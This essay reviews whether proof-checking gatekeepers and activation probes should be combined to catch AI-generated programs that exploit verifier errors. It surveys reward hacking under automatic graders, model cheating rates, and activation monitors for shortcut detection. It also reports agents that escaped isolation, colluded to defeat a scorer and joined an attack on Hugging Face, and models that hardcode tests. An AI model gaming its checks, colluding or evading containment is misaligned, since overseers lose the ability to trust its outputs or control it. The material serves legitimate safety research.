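One objection to combining the two checks is that either one, if it worked well enough, would make the other unnecessary. An operator who could tell from the generator's internals whether it had written a safe program wouldn't need a gatekeeper, and nobody would need to read those internals if a sound gatekeeper blocked every bad program.

Another commenter on Nanda's essay put forward a strong version of the first half. They argued that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out whatever might be hiding in the remaining 0.1%, and could then trust the result and use it in place of the original. Someone replied that, as far as they knew, existing explanations cover about 20 to 50% of the small parts of models that they try to explain. Another concern was that a reconstruction could carry over unwanted behaviour in details that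 only seemed to be understood.

Interpretability has improved since then. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire published a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audit treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job and that only 2 to 4% are not yet understood. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, discusses extracts in which Cammarata suggests that studying a network's own neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, though Cammarata labels this highly speculative. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

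Even if the 90% figure holds up, identifying what most neurons respond to is far from enough to predict what they will do together. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that responds to "diy" and "do it yourself". Knowing that wouldn't help a grid operator much with several thousand lines of control code.

Even a complete reading of the generator would reveal only its beliefs. The gatekeeper would be unnecessary only if those beliefs were also more accurate than the engineers' simulation. An operator who could fully read such a generator could just ask it whether the program was safe, and the first half of the dilemma would hold, but no operator is in that position today.

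Davidad's draft states the second half clearly. Asked about inner misalignment, where a network ends up with a different goal from the one its developers intended, davidad answers that formal checking could rule out the resulting bad behaviour entirely, relative to the specification, whatever its cause. This is correct, and for some outputs formal checking is enough. For example, a mathematician who has stated a theorem carefully and trusts the proof checker has no reason to care whether the author of the proof was scheming.

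Ammann's reply to critics of Guaranteed Safe AI extends this to hidden messages. A hostile generator might encode information in its choice among several acceptable answers. If the gatekeeper also demands a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification, the generator can only give that answer or decline, which leaves it one bit of influence. With *K* acceptable answers, its choice can carry up to log₂(*K* + 1) bits, counting the option to decline, or 10 bits for 1,023 answers. This limits a generator without reading its internals, but it suits problems with few solutions. A huge number of programs will keep a power grid's frequency within bounds, and renaming a variable in one of them produces another.

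The second half also needs more than a sound proof checker, since no proof can show that the world model and the specification are right. An operator who is 90% confident in the simulation still has a reason to look for evidence that it is wrong. Monitoring a system after approval makes sense for the same reason, though critics have similarly called it pointless for anyone who believes the guarantee. Engineers inspect bridges even when the design calculations came out right.

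Both checks can be partial, which answers the dilemma. A probe far too weak to replace the gatekeeper can still help find a mistake that the gatekeeper would miss by itself. Suppose the operator's probe can't determine whether a program is safe, but tends to respond when the generator represents a difference between the simulation and the real grid. It responds to a program that the verifier has passed. Engineers look into what is unusual about the program and find that it lets the frequency run low. They compare the simulation with records of past dips, discover that it leaves out the rooftop solar panels that disconnect when the frequency dips, and correct it. The verifier then rejects this program and later ones that depend on the same mistake.

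A partial check isn't necessarily worth having, though. The dilemma holds fully where one check is close to perfect for everything at stake, as with the mathematician's theorem. A milder version holds where the second check catches nothing the first one misses, or raises so many false alarms that people stop investigating them.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that whatever somebody wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. This objection is related to the dilemma but more troublesome. For the grid, it would mean spending the probe's budget on a better simulation, more people to attack it, or another AI that reads the generator's written reasoning. To answer the objection, the operator needs to know whether the probe finds more errors than those alternatives would for the same money, not just that gatekeepers are imperfect.

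### Positions on relying on one check

The case for putting the gatekeeper first rests partly on a judgement about which problem is easier. davidad's draft, which the 2024 programme thesis has largely replaced, relies on a "scientific sufficiency" hypothesis that people can train a world model accurate enough for the most important safety problems and still understand it as fully as they understand existing science. Davidad found this much more plausible than eliciting latent knowledge from an end-to-end policy, a single network trained to map observations directly to actions. Both problems are hard, and this judgement doesn't imply that reading a network is useless. The draft also notes that the two problems share research questions, such as where a machine's concepts differ from human ones.

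The critic in the LessWrong discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues thinks building such a model by hand is very likely unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. Defenders say the model need only predict the quantities in the specification. The critic answers that almost anything can affect those quantities, so the restriction may save very little work. The critic also thinks a perfectly readable world model would be no use for this purpose if it were only as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Skalse replied that safety proofs need deep knowledge of a narrow area, whereas GPT-3 had shallow knowledge of many areas. A detailed model of the human body might predict whether a chemical is harmful to swallow without containing anything about politics or poetry.

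The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The critic accepts that formal checks can improve safety where conventional tools already work, for example by proving that code doesn't leak secrets through how long it takes to run. They disagree about whether there are important cases that a purpose-built world model could check and existing tools can't. The answer probably depends on the domain, and the critic's doubts seem strongest for a gatekeeper that has to cover whatever a general-purpose AI might do.

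The critic also points out that if developers train a black-box network as the world model, they have to find out whether it predicts harm. That is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again, in a different network. Skalse concedes this for a network that predicts raw sensor data. So even if a gatekeeper makes it unnecessary to interpret the generator, developers may still have to interpret the world model.

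Ammann defends gatekeepers for a limited range of AI systems. Gatekeepers are meant to contain a powerful AI and get useful work out of it without trying to change its goals. The range starts with systems already capable enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands, and it excludes any AI that could discover and exploit new physical principles just by computing. This limit is sensible because no engineer could put an unknown physical effect into the world model. It also means that premise 2 becomes a bigger problem for gatekeepers as generators improve.

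Advocates of reading a model's internals start by arguing that its outputs leave out information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI systems can't be used in many financial and safety-critical settings because they are opaque, which prevents developers from fully setting limits on their behaviour. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the research organization FAR.AI, makes a more detailed case. "White-box" tools use a model's internals, while "black-box" tools use only its inputs and outputs.

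The team trained a model to solve a programming problem by hardcoding the answer to the one available test, then give a dubious justification. A weaker language model monitoring it accepted the solution, even after being warned to look for hardcoding. Another model had a secret habit of using the word "incidentally" in answers about physics. When a black-box monitor questioned it, the model denied having any such goal unless it was given a password.

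FAR.AI argues that a probe would avoid some of these problems. A probe doesn't have to be as capable as the model it watches, and it has no goals that the model could appeal to. Strategic deception probably also requires the model to internally track the truth it is hiding. FAR.AI admits that probes may fail on unfamiliar data, and considers it risky to rely on lie detection alone when deploying an untrusted model.

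Only part of this applies to gatekeepers. The monitors in these experiments were language models, and a proof checker, unlike them, can't be persuaded to accept a bad argument. But it checks only the generator's answers, and as the secret habit illustrates, a generator may represent something important that never appears in them. For the grid operator, this matters mainly when the missing information concerns an error in the simulation or the specification, since a sound verifier will catch other problems.

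In the 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda considers interpretability worth having as one safeguard among several, provided that its mistakes differ from those of the others. Nanda no longer believes that it offers a highly reliable way to catch deception in superintelligent systems, and is just as doubtful about black-box methods. Nanda tentatively suggests that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and expects neither approach to reach that level without a breakthrough.

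Nanda's later statements are mostly consistent with this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described becoming "a big convert to probes" and called for a portfolio of methods. At the end of 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because progress had been disappointing. A companion post proposes using interpretability to investigate particular incidents, such as whether a model that put a security hole in some code was scheming or confused. The team calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". This fits well with the looser kind of hybrid, in which engineers look for a fault when the probe raises an alarm but treat the absence of an alarm as only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

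### Useful, necessary and sufficient

People who favour using both checks may mean that both are useful, that both are necessary, or that together they are sufficient. The five premises support only the first claim. Even a probe that catches a modest share of false acceptances could be worth running if it takes little compute and the false alarms are manageable. Nanda and FAR.AI both recommend combining methods, but they mostly mean pairing probes with monitors that read outputs, and neither argues for proof-based gatekeepers.

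Showing that both checks are necessary seems very hard, because it would require ruling out every other way of getting the same safety. The mathematician with a carefully stated theorem doesn't need a probe. A grid operator might manage without one by keeping a cautious backup controller ready and approving the main program for only a few seconds at a time. FAR.AI accepts that sufficiently rigorous controls could in principle keep a misaligned model from doing large-scale harm, although it thinks current ones fall short. A general chatbot may have no gatekeeper of this kind to combine with interpretability, because nobody can write an adequate specification for it.

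The argument doesn't support its strongest claim, that the two checks suffice. Suppose the engineers didn't know that the solar panels disconnect, and the generator learned about the grid only from their simulation. The generator then writes a program that lets the frequency run low. Even with a stricter proof and a better probe, the verifier would pass the program because the simulation is wrong, and the monitor wouldn't flag it because the generator doesn't represent anything as wrong.

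## How a generator finds its verifier's errors

Loophole search, which finds outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts, takes three main forms. In *blind selection*, the generator makes many attempts, a few go wrong in ways the verifier can't detect, and the verifier accepts them as well as the good ones. In a *reinforced habit*, training has rewarded a kind of output that the verifier overrates, and the generator now produces it routinely. In *deliberate planning*, the generator works out how the verifier judges outputs and tailors its output to get accepted.

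On the grid, each of these can produce the same program, one that saves money by letting the frequency run low. The program might be one of 10,000 random variations. Training might have rewarded programs that saved money until the generator wrote low-frequency ones by default. Or the generator might have noticed that solar panels never disconnect in the simulation and taken advantage of it. The verifier gets the same code in all three cases and passes it.

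The generator's internals would probably differ depending on whether it exploits the verifier's weakness through planning, a habit learned in training, or blind selection. A generator that plans has to represent the weakness, although it may also conceal this. A generator acting from habit may not represent the weakness, but comparing the network before and after training might still reveal the change. Blind selection may leave no trace in the network, because the generator wrote the bad program in the same way as the good ones and the search happened outside the network, in the cycle of trying and checking.

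Real cases can mix these forms. For example, a capable model may come to understand why one of its habits pays.

### Selection among many attempts

Suppose an attempt is good with probability *p*, and the verifier wrongly accepts a bad attempt with probability *q*. Assume that it accepts every good one. Accepted good attempts then make up a share *p* of all attempts, and accepted bad ones a share *q*(1 − *p*). The share of accepted outputs that are bad is therefore

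*q*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *q*(1 − *p*))

A verifier with *q* = 0.001 rejects 99.9% of bad attempts. If one attempt in 10 is good, about 0.9% of the accepted outputs are bad. That share rises to about 50% if one in 1,000 is good, and to 91% if one in 10,000 is. The verifier is equally strict in each case, but harder tasks yield fewer good attempts, so errors make up more of what it accepts. This happens even if nothing in the system is trying to get errors accepted.

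Running the generator until something passes doesn't make the passing program more likely to be good. If one attempt in 1,000 is good and the verifier wrongly accepts about one bad attempt in 1,000, the operator will need about 500 attempts on average, and the program that passes is as likely to be bad as good. To reduce the share of bad programs among those that pass to 1%, the operator would need a verifier that wrongly accepts only about one bad attempt in 100,000.

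This makes a verifier's measured accuracy hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. On 450 runs that people had labelled, the verifier in *Gaia2*, the simulated environment for AI assistants, agreed with the labels 98% of the time. It passed 95% of the successes, and 99% of the runs it passed were real successes. These figures imply that about a third of the runs were successes and that the verifier passed roughly 0.5% of the failures. If only one run in 200 succeeded, about half of the runs it passed would be failures at the same error rates.

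The formula also treats *q* as a constant, but a real verifier's errors cluster around certain kinds of mistakes. A simulation without the solar panels will pass nearly every program whose only fault is running the frequency too low. So *q* depends on which mistakes the generator tends to make, and training changes those.

### How training makes errors more common

When the verifier's score is also the training signal, each wrong answer the verifier accepts makes similar wrong answers more likely. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when these errors crowd out correct answers. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training against an automatic grader.) The verifier in their model never changes and accepts every correct answer. It gives a reward of 1 to the answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. Training raises the average reward in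 smooth, exact steps, without the randomness of real training.

Let *A* be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and *h* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then *A*(1 − *h*). In this model *A* never falls, but nothing holds *h* down. If *A* rises from 60% to 80% while *h* rises from 30% to 55%, the reward looks healthy, yet correct answers fall from 42% to 36%. In general, correctness is falling whenever

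*A* × (rate of increase of *h*) > (1 − *h*) × (rate of increase of *A*)

Whether *h* grows depends on how changes to the network's weights affect each kind of answer. Let *c* be the direction of change that raises the log-probability of correct answers fastest, and let *e* and *r* be the same for accepted errors and rejected answers. Then *h* grows exactly when

(*e* − *c*)·(*c* − *r*) + *h*‖*e* − *c*‖² > 0

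Moya and colleagues call the second term *hack bias*. Accepted errors contribute to each training step in proportion to their share, so this term is never negative, and it grows as errors become more common if the directions stay the same. The first term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour errors over correct answers. For example, learning to cut costs might help the grid's generator get programs accepted, but also push it towards running the frequency low. If leakage is negative enough, training reduces the share of errors.

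In the simplest case, the generator chooses among three answers, one of each kind, and training adjusts a separate score for each. The more common of the two accepted answers then increases its lead over the other. Errors outnumber correct answers mainly on hard tasks, so in this example selection creates the problem and training makes it worse. Moya and colleagues don't assume that every neural network behaves this way.

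In their simulations, which use a somewhat richer policy, the outcome similarly depended on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When half were wrong, correctness fell throughout. When 30% were wrong, it rose and then fell. When 10% were wrong, correctness and reward both improved for as long as the simulation ran.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The set-up made this extreme result more likely, because the hint offered an easy way to cheat and the researchers had already taught the model to give some wrong answers that the verifier would accept.

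### Which errors do the most damage

For most tasks nobody can compute the true score of every answer, so the harm a flawed verifier does is hard to measure. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by using access rules, which decide whether to allow or block a request from an AI agent. The rules depend on ten features of the request, such as the tool involved and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every minimal set of features that settles a decision.

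The language model had to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. The true score, which runs up to 1, rewards citing the features that matter and penalizes citing others. The researchers built seven kinds of flawed verifier, each with a single type of defect, and trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps while also computing the true score. That score started at 0.731 on rules the model had not trained on. Where the table gives two scores for one verifier, they come from runs with different random seeds.

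| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | Explanations improved |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | The model padded its explanations |
| Rewards relevant features but doesn't penalize irrelevant ones | 0.692 | The model padded its explanations |
| Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 | Almost everything passed, so 137 of 150 steps taught nothing |
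| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 | Slightly weaker learning |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | Noise swamped the signal |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 | Noise swamped the signal |
| Can't distinguish some similar features | 0.844, 0.806 | Little harm |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 | Little harm |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 | Little harm |

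Padding an explanation with unneeded features is the clearest case of loophole search. If three features settle a decision, eight features that include those three also settle it, so a verifier that checks only for sufficiency can't detect the extra five. In one run, this verifier reported a final score of 0.940 on the unfamiliar rules while the true score fell to 0.667. The explanations didn't get longer, so a developer monitoring their length would have missed the problem. A habit of citing more features was enough to produce this result, and the model didn't need to understand the verifier.

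A verifier can often be wrong without doing much damage, as long as it ranks better answers above worse ones. Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave the verifiers pairs of prepared explanations and counted how often each verifier preferred the worse one. The sufficiency check did so 20.8% of the time. They also recorded whether each verifier tended to overrate or underrate answers. In the original experiments, overrating did 2.3 times as much damage as underrating for the same amount of misranking. This makes sense, because the generator can learn to produce the answers a verifier overrates, whereas underrating good answers mostly wastes training.

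The direction of these results is more certain than their size. When the researchers repeated the sufficiency experiment with a different implementation, the true score was lower than with an exact verifier in all 10 runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.218 originally, and they couldn't explain the difference. All the models were also small.

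A model may have to do the task fairly well before it can exploit its verifier's errors. A Phi-3.5-mini model that started with a true score of 0.672 lost only 0.017 when trained against the sufficiency check. After more preparatory training, it started at 0.764 and lost 0.087. This one comparison is thin evidence that more capable generators exploit more errors in general.

The model also kept padding when the task changed, citing nearly every feature on real access policies it hadn't trained on. It even got the highest overall score of the models compared, because the scoring formula happened to favour indiscriminate citation on those policies. So a habit learned from one verifier can persist under new rules, and a good average score can hide it.

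The agent that learned to overwhelm Gaia2's language-model judge with code found a similar weakness in a more realistic setting. It was training on search tasks, such as working out which city most of the user's friends live in. Only the final answer to the user counts in these tasks, so a single misjudgement can pass a failed run. The exploit was easy to recognize because nobody expects a block of code in reply to that question. Padding an answer with plausible reasons, or running a grid's frequency slightly low, would be much harder to spot.

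### What the training record can't reveal

Developers keep extensive records of training, but Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can guarantee finding the accepted errors from such records alone. This holds even when the record contains every prompt, answer and verdict, together with the network's weights, probabilities and gradients throughout training.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, rooftop solar panels stay connected when the frequency dips, so every program the verifier accepts is good. In the other, they disconnect, and some accepted programs are bad. The simulation is the same in both worlds, so if training starts from the same network and uses the same random choices, the generator writes the same programs, the verifier returns the same verdicts, and training makes the same changes to the weights. Because the two records are identical, a monitor that reads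 only the record must raise the alarm equally often in both worlds. Its catch rate in the bad world therefore equals its false-alarm rate in the good one, however many verdicts are collected from the same verifier.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't show which ones. For any division of the accepted answers into right and wrong, the opposite division fits the record equally well. So whatever a monitor predicts about the accepted answers, it is wrong at least half the time under one of the two divisions. Suppose a change to the training makes errors rarer without reducing correct answers under one division. Under the opposite division, the same change makes correct answers rarer without reducing errors, so no method that uses only the record can guarantee an improvement under both.

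These results rule out a guarantee that holds whatever the truth is, but some monitors may still work in practice. An engineer who knows that solar panels do disconnect can discard one of the two worlds. But that knowledge has to come from outside the verifier, which is the main reason to look for evidence there.

The theorem covers activations, so they do not count as outside evidence. The record in the proof includes the weights and anything computed from them, and activations are computed from the weights and an input. If the generator learned about the grid only from the simulation, its activations are identical in the two worlds, and no probe can show which world the operator is in.

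However, outside information can enter through the labels used to fit a probe or through what the generator learned before this training began. If engineers fit a probe to programs they have checked against records of the real grid, the probe draws on facts that the verifier never supplied. A language model has also usually been trained on a great deal of text about the real world, perhaps including reports on solar panels that disconnect. The proof leaves out this earlier knowledge because it holds the starting network fixed while varying the truth. In reality, a network trained on accurate reports would probably start out different in a world where the panels stayed connected.

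So activations can be evidence about the verifier's errors to the extent that something other than the verifier shaped them or helped people interpret them. Developers who rely on the generator's prior knowledge also assume that its representations track the truth, and they would need some independently checked cases to test that assumption.

The most direct outside evidence is an *audit*, in which someone determines whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the training. Their method pushes the weights away from the errors auditors found, but only in directions that don't change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Accepted answers are either correct or wrong, so any probability this push takes from the errors goes to correct answers. In the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when auditors checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked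 a quarter of them.

The formal guarantee requires a strong enough correction and audits that cover every error the generator makes. Partial auditing worked in the experiment, but checking a row of digits takes little work. To audit a grid program, engineers might have to compare it with years of records or try it on an isolated part of the network. They could do only a few such audits, so an internal monitor that helped them choose which programs to audit could be useful even if it was often wrong.

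### Agents that investigate their scorer

Deliberate planning has already happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, covers a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on a large number of AI agents. Many of the agents had accidentally received tasks with no legitimate solution. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and many of them worked together to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

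METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that this was also the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Because there were about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any exact count.

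The agents were also wrong about the scorer. They believed it would check whether they had reached the answer in the intended way and put a lot of work into getting past that check, but OpenAI hadn't implemented it. A shortcut they had discovered within hours would have been enough. A generator may therefore plan around a check that doesn't exist or fail to realize that an easy loophole would work, and even a perfect reading of its plans would contain the same mistakes.

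Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This complicates internal monitoring, because the agent that submits an output may not be the one that looked for the loophole. But the agents showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, even when they wanted to hide other evidence from the scorer. METR isn't sure why, and it would be unwise to count on other models being as open.

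Cheating on a smaller scale is common, though rates vary widely between models. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan published results from a 25-scenario test. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

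Gray Swan's target is very close to 0%, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. But the opportunities may not be independent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) had models play series of ten word games with a hidden solution file they could access. Once a model had used the file, it almost always did so again in the same series. Cheating may therefore be concentrated in fewer runs than the calculation suggests, with more of it in each.

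The rates also depend heavily on the test. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four models on two older benchmarks. All four cheated on at least 78% of the impossible tasks in one, and on at most 2% of the tasks in the other. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A grid operator could use such figures to avoid the worst models, but would need tests on grid programs to estimate how often a particular generator will cheat on them.

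In their own benchmark, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni left solutions and tests in a folder marked as off limits and recorded when agents opened them. After a general instruction to avoid unintended shortcuts was added, the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol opened them fell from 34.5% to 15.9%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8%. Agents also tended to cheat more on harder tasks, as most models did in the games. The selection formula, which holds *q* fixed as *p* falls, may therefore be too optimistic. If *q* rises from 0.001 to 0.01 on tasks where one attempt in 1,000 is good, the bad share of accepted outputs rises from 50% to 91%.

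A model can cheat without hiding it. In one run on that benchmark, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full solution and matched its own program to it. It told the user this in its final report and offered to redo the work without the file. A probe for deception might not have responded to that run.

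## Detecting loophole search from the generator's activations

A probe for deception may not flag a model that cheats openly, so some researchers train monitors to detect the cheating itself. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor, which reads a coding agent's activations. They compared it with a check of the agent's finished files and then combined the two, so their study is a fairly direct test of a hybrid design.

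### The coding task and its two labels

The agent, Qwen3-8B, is an open language model with 8 billion parameters. It was asked to solve programming-competition problems, with up to three turns per problem. It worked with two files, a solution and a set of visible tests that ran the solution on example cases. If the tests failed, it received the results and could try again. In one version of the task the agent could edit both files, and in the other it could edit only the solution. Jiang and colleagues also kept 12 tests per problem hidden from the agent.

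The visible tests serve as the verifier here, and the hidden tests provide independent evidence of its mistakes. An agent can pass the visible tests without solving the problem, for instance by deleting a failing case or by writing a program that recognizes the example inputs and prints the expected outputs.

The study produced 173,561 labelled runs. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, read the files and test results of 136,900 of them and decided whether each contained a shortcut. The remaining runs had failed the visible tests without changing them, so Jiang and colleagues counted them as honest. The labels seem fairly reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the judge on 95.9% of about 107,000 earlier runs, and a human annotator, with some help from a language model, agreed with the final labels on 97% of a sample of 305.

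Each run has two labels. The *attempt* label applies whenever the final files contain a shortcut. The *success* label also requires that the run passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. If two visible tests fail and the agent deletes one of them, the other still fails, so the run counts as an attempt but not as a success.

This choice of label mattered a great deal on problems with editable tests. Monitors trained on the success label were often worse than chance at detecting attempts, with AUCs from 0.13 to 0.65, while monitors trained on the attempt label reached 0.96 to 0.998. Only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in that part of the training data had succeeded, so the success label marked nearly all the cheating as honest work. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the whole gap. When Jiang and colleagues used only as many attempts as successes, an activation monitor trained on the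 attempts still reached 0.94, against 0.44 for one trained on the successes. The gap was much smaller with read-only tests, where most attempts succeed.

A grid operator could make the same mistake by training a probe only on programs that exploited a fault in the simulation and passed the verifier. Exploits that the verifier rejected would then count as good behaviour. These are also much easier to collect, because the verifier has already found something wrong with them.

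### From token activations to one score

For each token in the final turn, the monitor records activations at two of the agent's 36 layers, joins them into one list of 8,192 numbers, rescales them, and scores the token as an ordinary probe would. The turn's score is the average of the eight highest token scores, a method called MultiMax. This helps because a shortcut may take up only one line of a long answer. If eight tokens out of 600 score 5 and the rest score 0, the MultiMax score is 5, while a plain average would be about 0.07. The training labels apply to whole runs, so nobody has to mark which tokens contain the shortcut.

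For comparison, Jiang and colleagues fitted a second detector to 22 simple features of the finished files. These include how the tests have changed and whether expected outputs from the visible tests appear in the solution. The combined detector adds the file score to three activation scores (MultiMax and two that pool the tokens differently), with all four on a common scale and equally weighted.

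The generator cheats more often on some problems than on others, so a monitor could get a good AUC by recognizing the problem instead of the behaviour. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared cheating and honest runs only within the same problem, and averaged the results over the 239 test problems that had both. None of these problems appeared in training.

| Evidence | AUC, all problems | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests | Shortcuts caught at 1% false alarms |
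|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 75% |
| Activations while writing (MultiMax) | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 92% |
| Combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 99% |
| Activations while re-reading the finished files | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 98% |

When the agent can edit the tests, the files are better evidence than the activations, because comparing the old and new versions exposes most tampering. The activations are better evidence when any shortcut has to be in the solution itself. Although the AUCs are close, at a 1% false-alarm rate the file check misses a quarter of the shortcuts, the activation monitor misses 8%, and the combination misses less than 1%.

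The runs that matter for a gatekeeper are the ones that passed the visible tests. With read-only tests and a 1% false-alarm rate, the file check caught 88% of the shortcuts among these runs, while the activation monitor and the combination of the two each caught nearly all of them. This is some of the more direct evidence that an internal monitor can catch what a verifier misses. With editable tests, only 17 problems had both honest and cheating runs that passed. The file check did better on those problems, with an AUC of 0.969 against 0.906, but the uncertainty is large.

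Combining the evidence doesn't always help. Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with editable tests on another 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose shortcuts were almost all edits to the tests. File features alone scored 0.995 and MultiMax scored 0.920. Giving the weaker MultiMax evidence equal weight made the combination slightly worse than file features alone, at 0.987.

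### Did the activations reveal anything the files didn't?

For the last row of the table, Jiang and colleagues gave the finished files back to Qwen3-8B and read its activations as it processed them. This worked as well as the combined detector without using anything from the process of writing the code. It required an extra pass through the model, about 32 milliseconds compared with 8. So in this task, reading the generator's activations as it writes saves time but doesn't seem to provide evidence that a good detector couldn't get from the finished files.

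The shortcuts were also fairly easy to see in the code. In the read-only version, 93% of the cheating solutions named the shortcut in a comment. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, seven simple features of the code, such as the share of expected outputs it contained, distinguished cheating solutions from the rest with an AUC of 0.983.

Because the labels came from the judge, this experiment can hardly show that a monitor catches shortcuts the judge misses. The judge decided from the final files and test results, so a shortcut that left no trace in them would be labeled honest, and a monitor's detection of it would be scored as a false alarm. The case for hybrids depends heavily on such hidden shortcuts. A grid program that lets the frequency run low may contain nothing that looks like cheating, and the only evidence might be in what the generator represents about the simulation.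 To test whether a monitor can find such evidence, researchers would need labels from another source, such as a fault they had planted themselves.

### Accuracy before the turn ends

A monitor that reads activations can give a score while the agent is still writing. Jiang and colleagues replayed stored runs and stopped partway through the final turn. MultiMax had an AUC of 0.79 after 10% of the turn, 0.92 at the halfway point, 0.95 at three quarters and 0.98 at 90%. After 10% of the turn, its AUC was higher with editable tests (0.89) than with read-only ones (0.62). With read-only tests, it reached 0.87 by the halfway point.

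It is easy to read too much into these figures. When the last turn was 10% complete, the average run was already about half finished, because the earlier turns count towards the run. The model's activations also depend on those turns, so an early score may partly reflect a history of failed tests. The researchers measured progress towards the end of the turn, not towards the moment the shortcut began, and they say the results don't establish that the shortcut can be detected before it happens.

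For a gatekeeper that releases nothing until its checks are finished, early warning would mainly save some computing. For an agent that sends emails or operates switches as it works, the main benefit might be stopping it before the harmful step, and that would need a separate test.

### Prompts that allowed cheating

Jiang and colleagues had told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". In the read-only version, they even told it that a program that recognized the example inputs and printed the answers would count as success. They added this after an earlier prompt had produced no cheating in 160 attempts.

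They also tried the monitors, without refitting them, on more neutral prompts. When they removed the permission from the read-only prompt, 37 of 4,000 runs (0.9%) contained a shortcut, down from 22%. At the threshold that gave 1% false alarms in the main test, MultiMax caught 27 of the 37 and flagged about four of the 3,963 honest runs. That's encouraging, but the 37 shortcuts came from just 10 problems.

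With editable tests, removing "by any means necessary" from the prompt made little difference. The generator still took a shortcut in about 19.5% of runs, compared with 16.3% under the original prompt. Without the phrase, the monitor caught 82% of the runs with a shortcut and flagged 3% of the runs without one. Jiang and colleagues report these checks for the separate monitors but not for the combined one, so it isn't known whether the combined monitor would keep its advantage under them.

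Although the dataset is large, most of the rest of the evidence concerns one small model and one collection of problems. Nobody tried to design outputs to get past the detector. A deployed model could also cheat in ways that the judge's categories don't cover.

### Labelling the model instead of the output

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained a monitor without judging individual outputs. They made two variants of each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one trained on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. Sparse autoencoders turned both variants' activations into features, and a classifier for each of the last four layers learned to tell which variant had produced a given token. The final score was the average over tokens and layers.

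The researchers then tested the monitor on variants left out of its training. These variants' own training data contained 5% to 90% reward hacking, and the monitor's scores generally rose with that percentage. The researchers also compared the monitor's classifications of individual answers with GPT-4o's, using F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught. For models with some training in hacking, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

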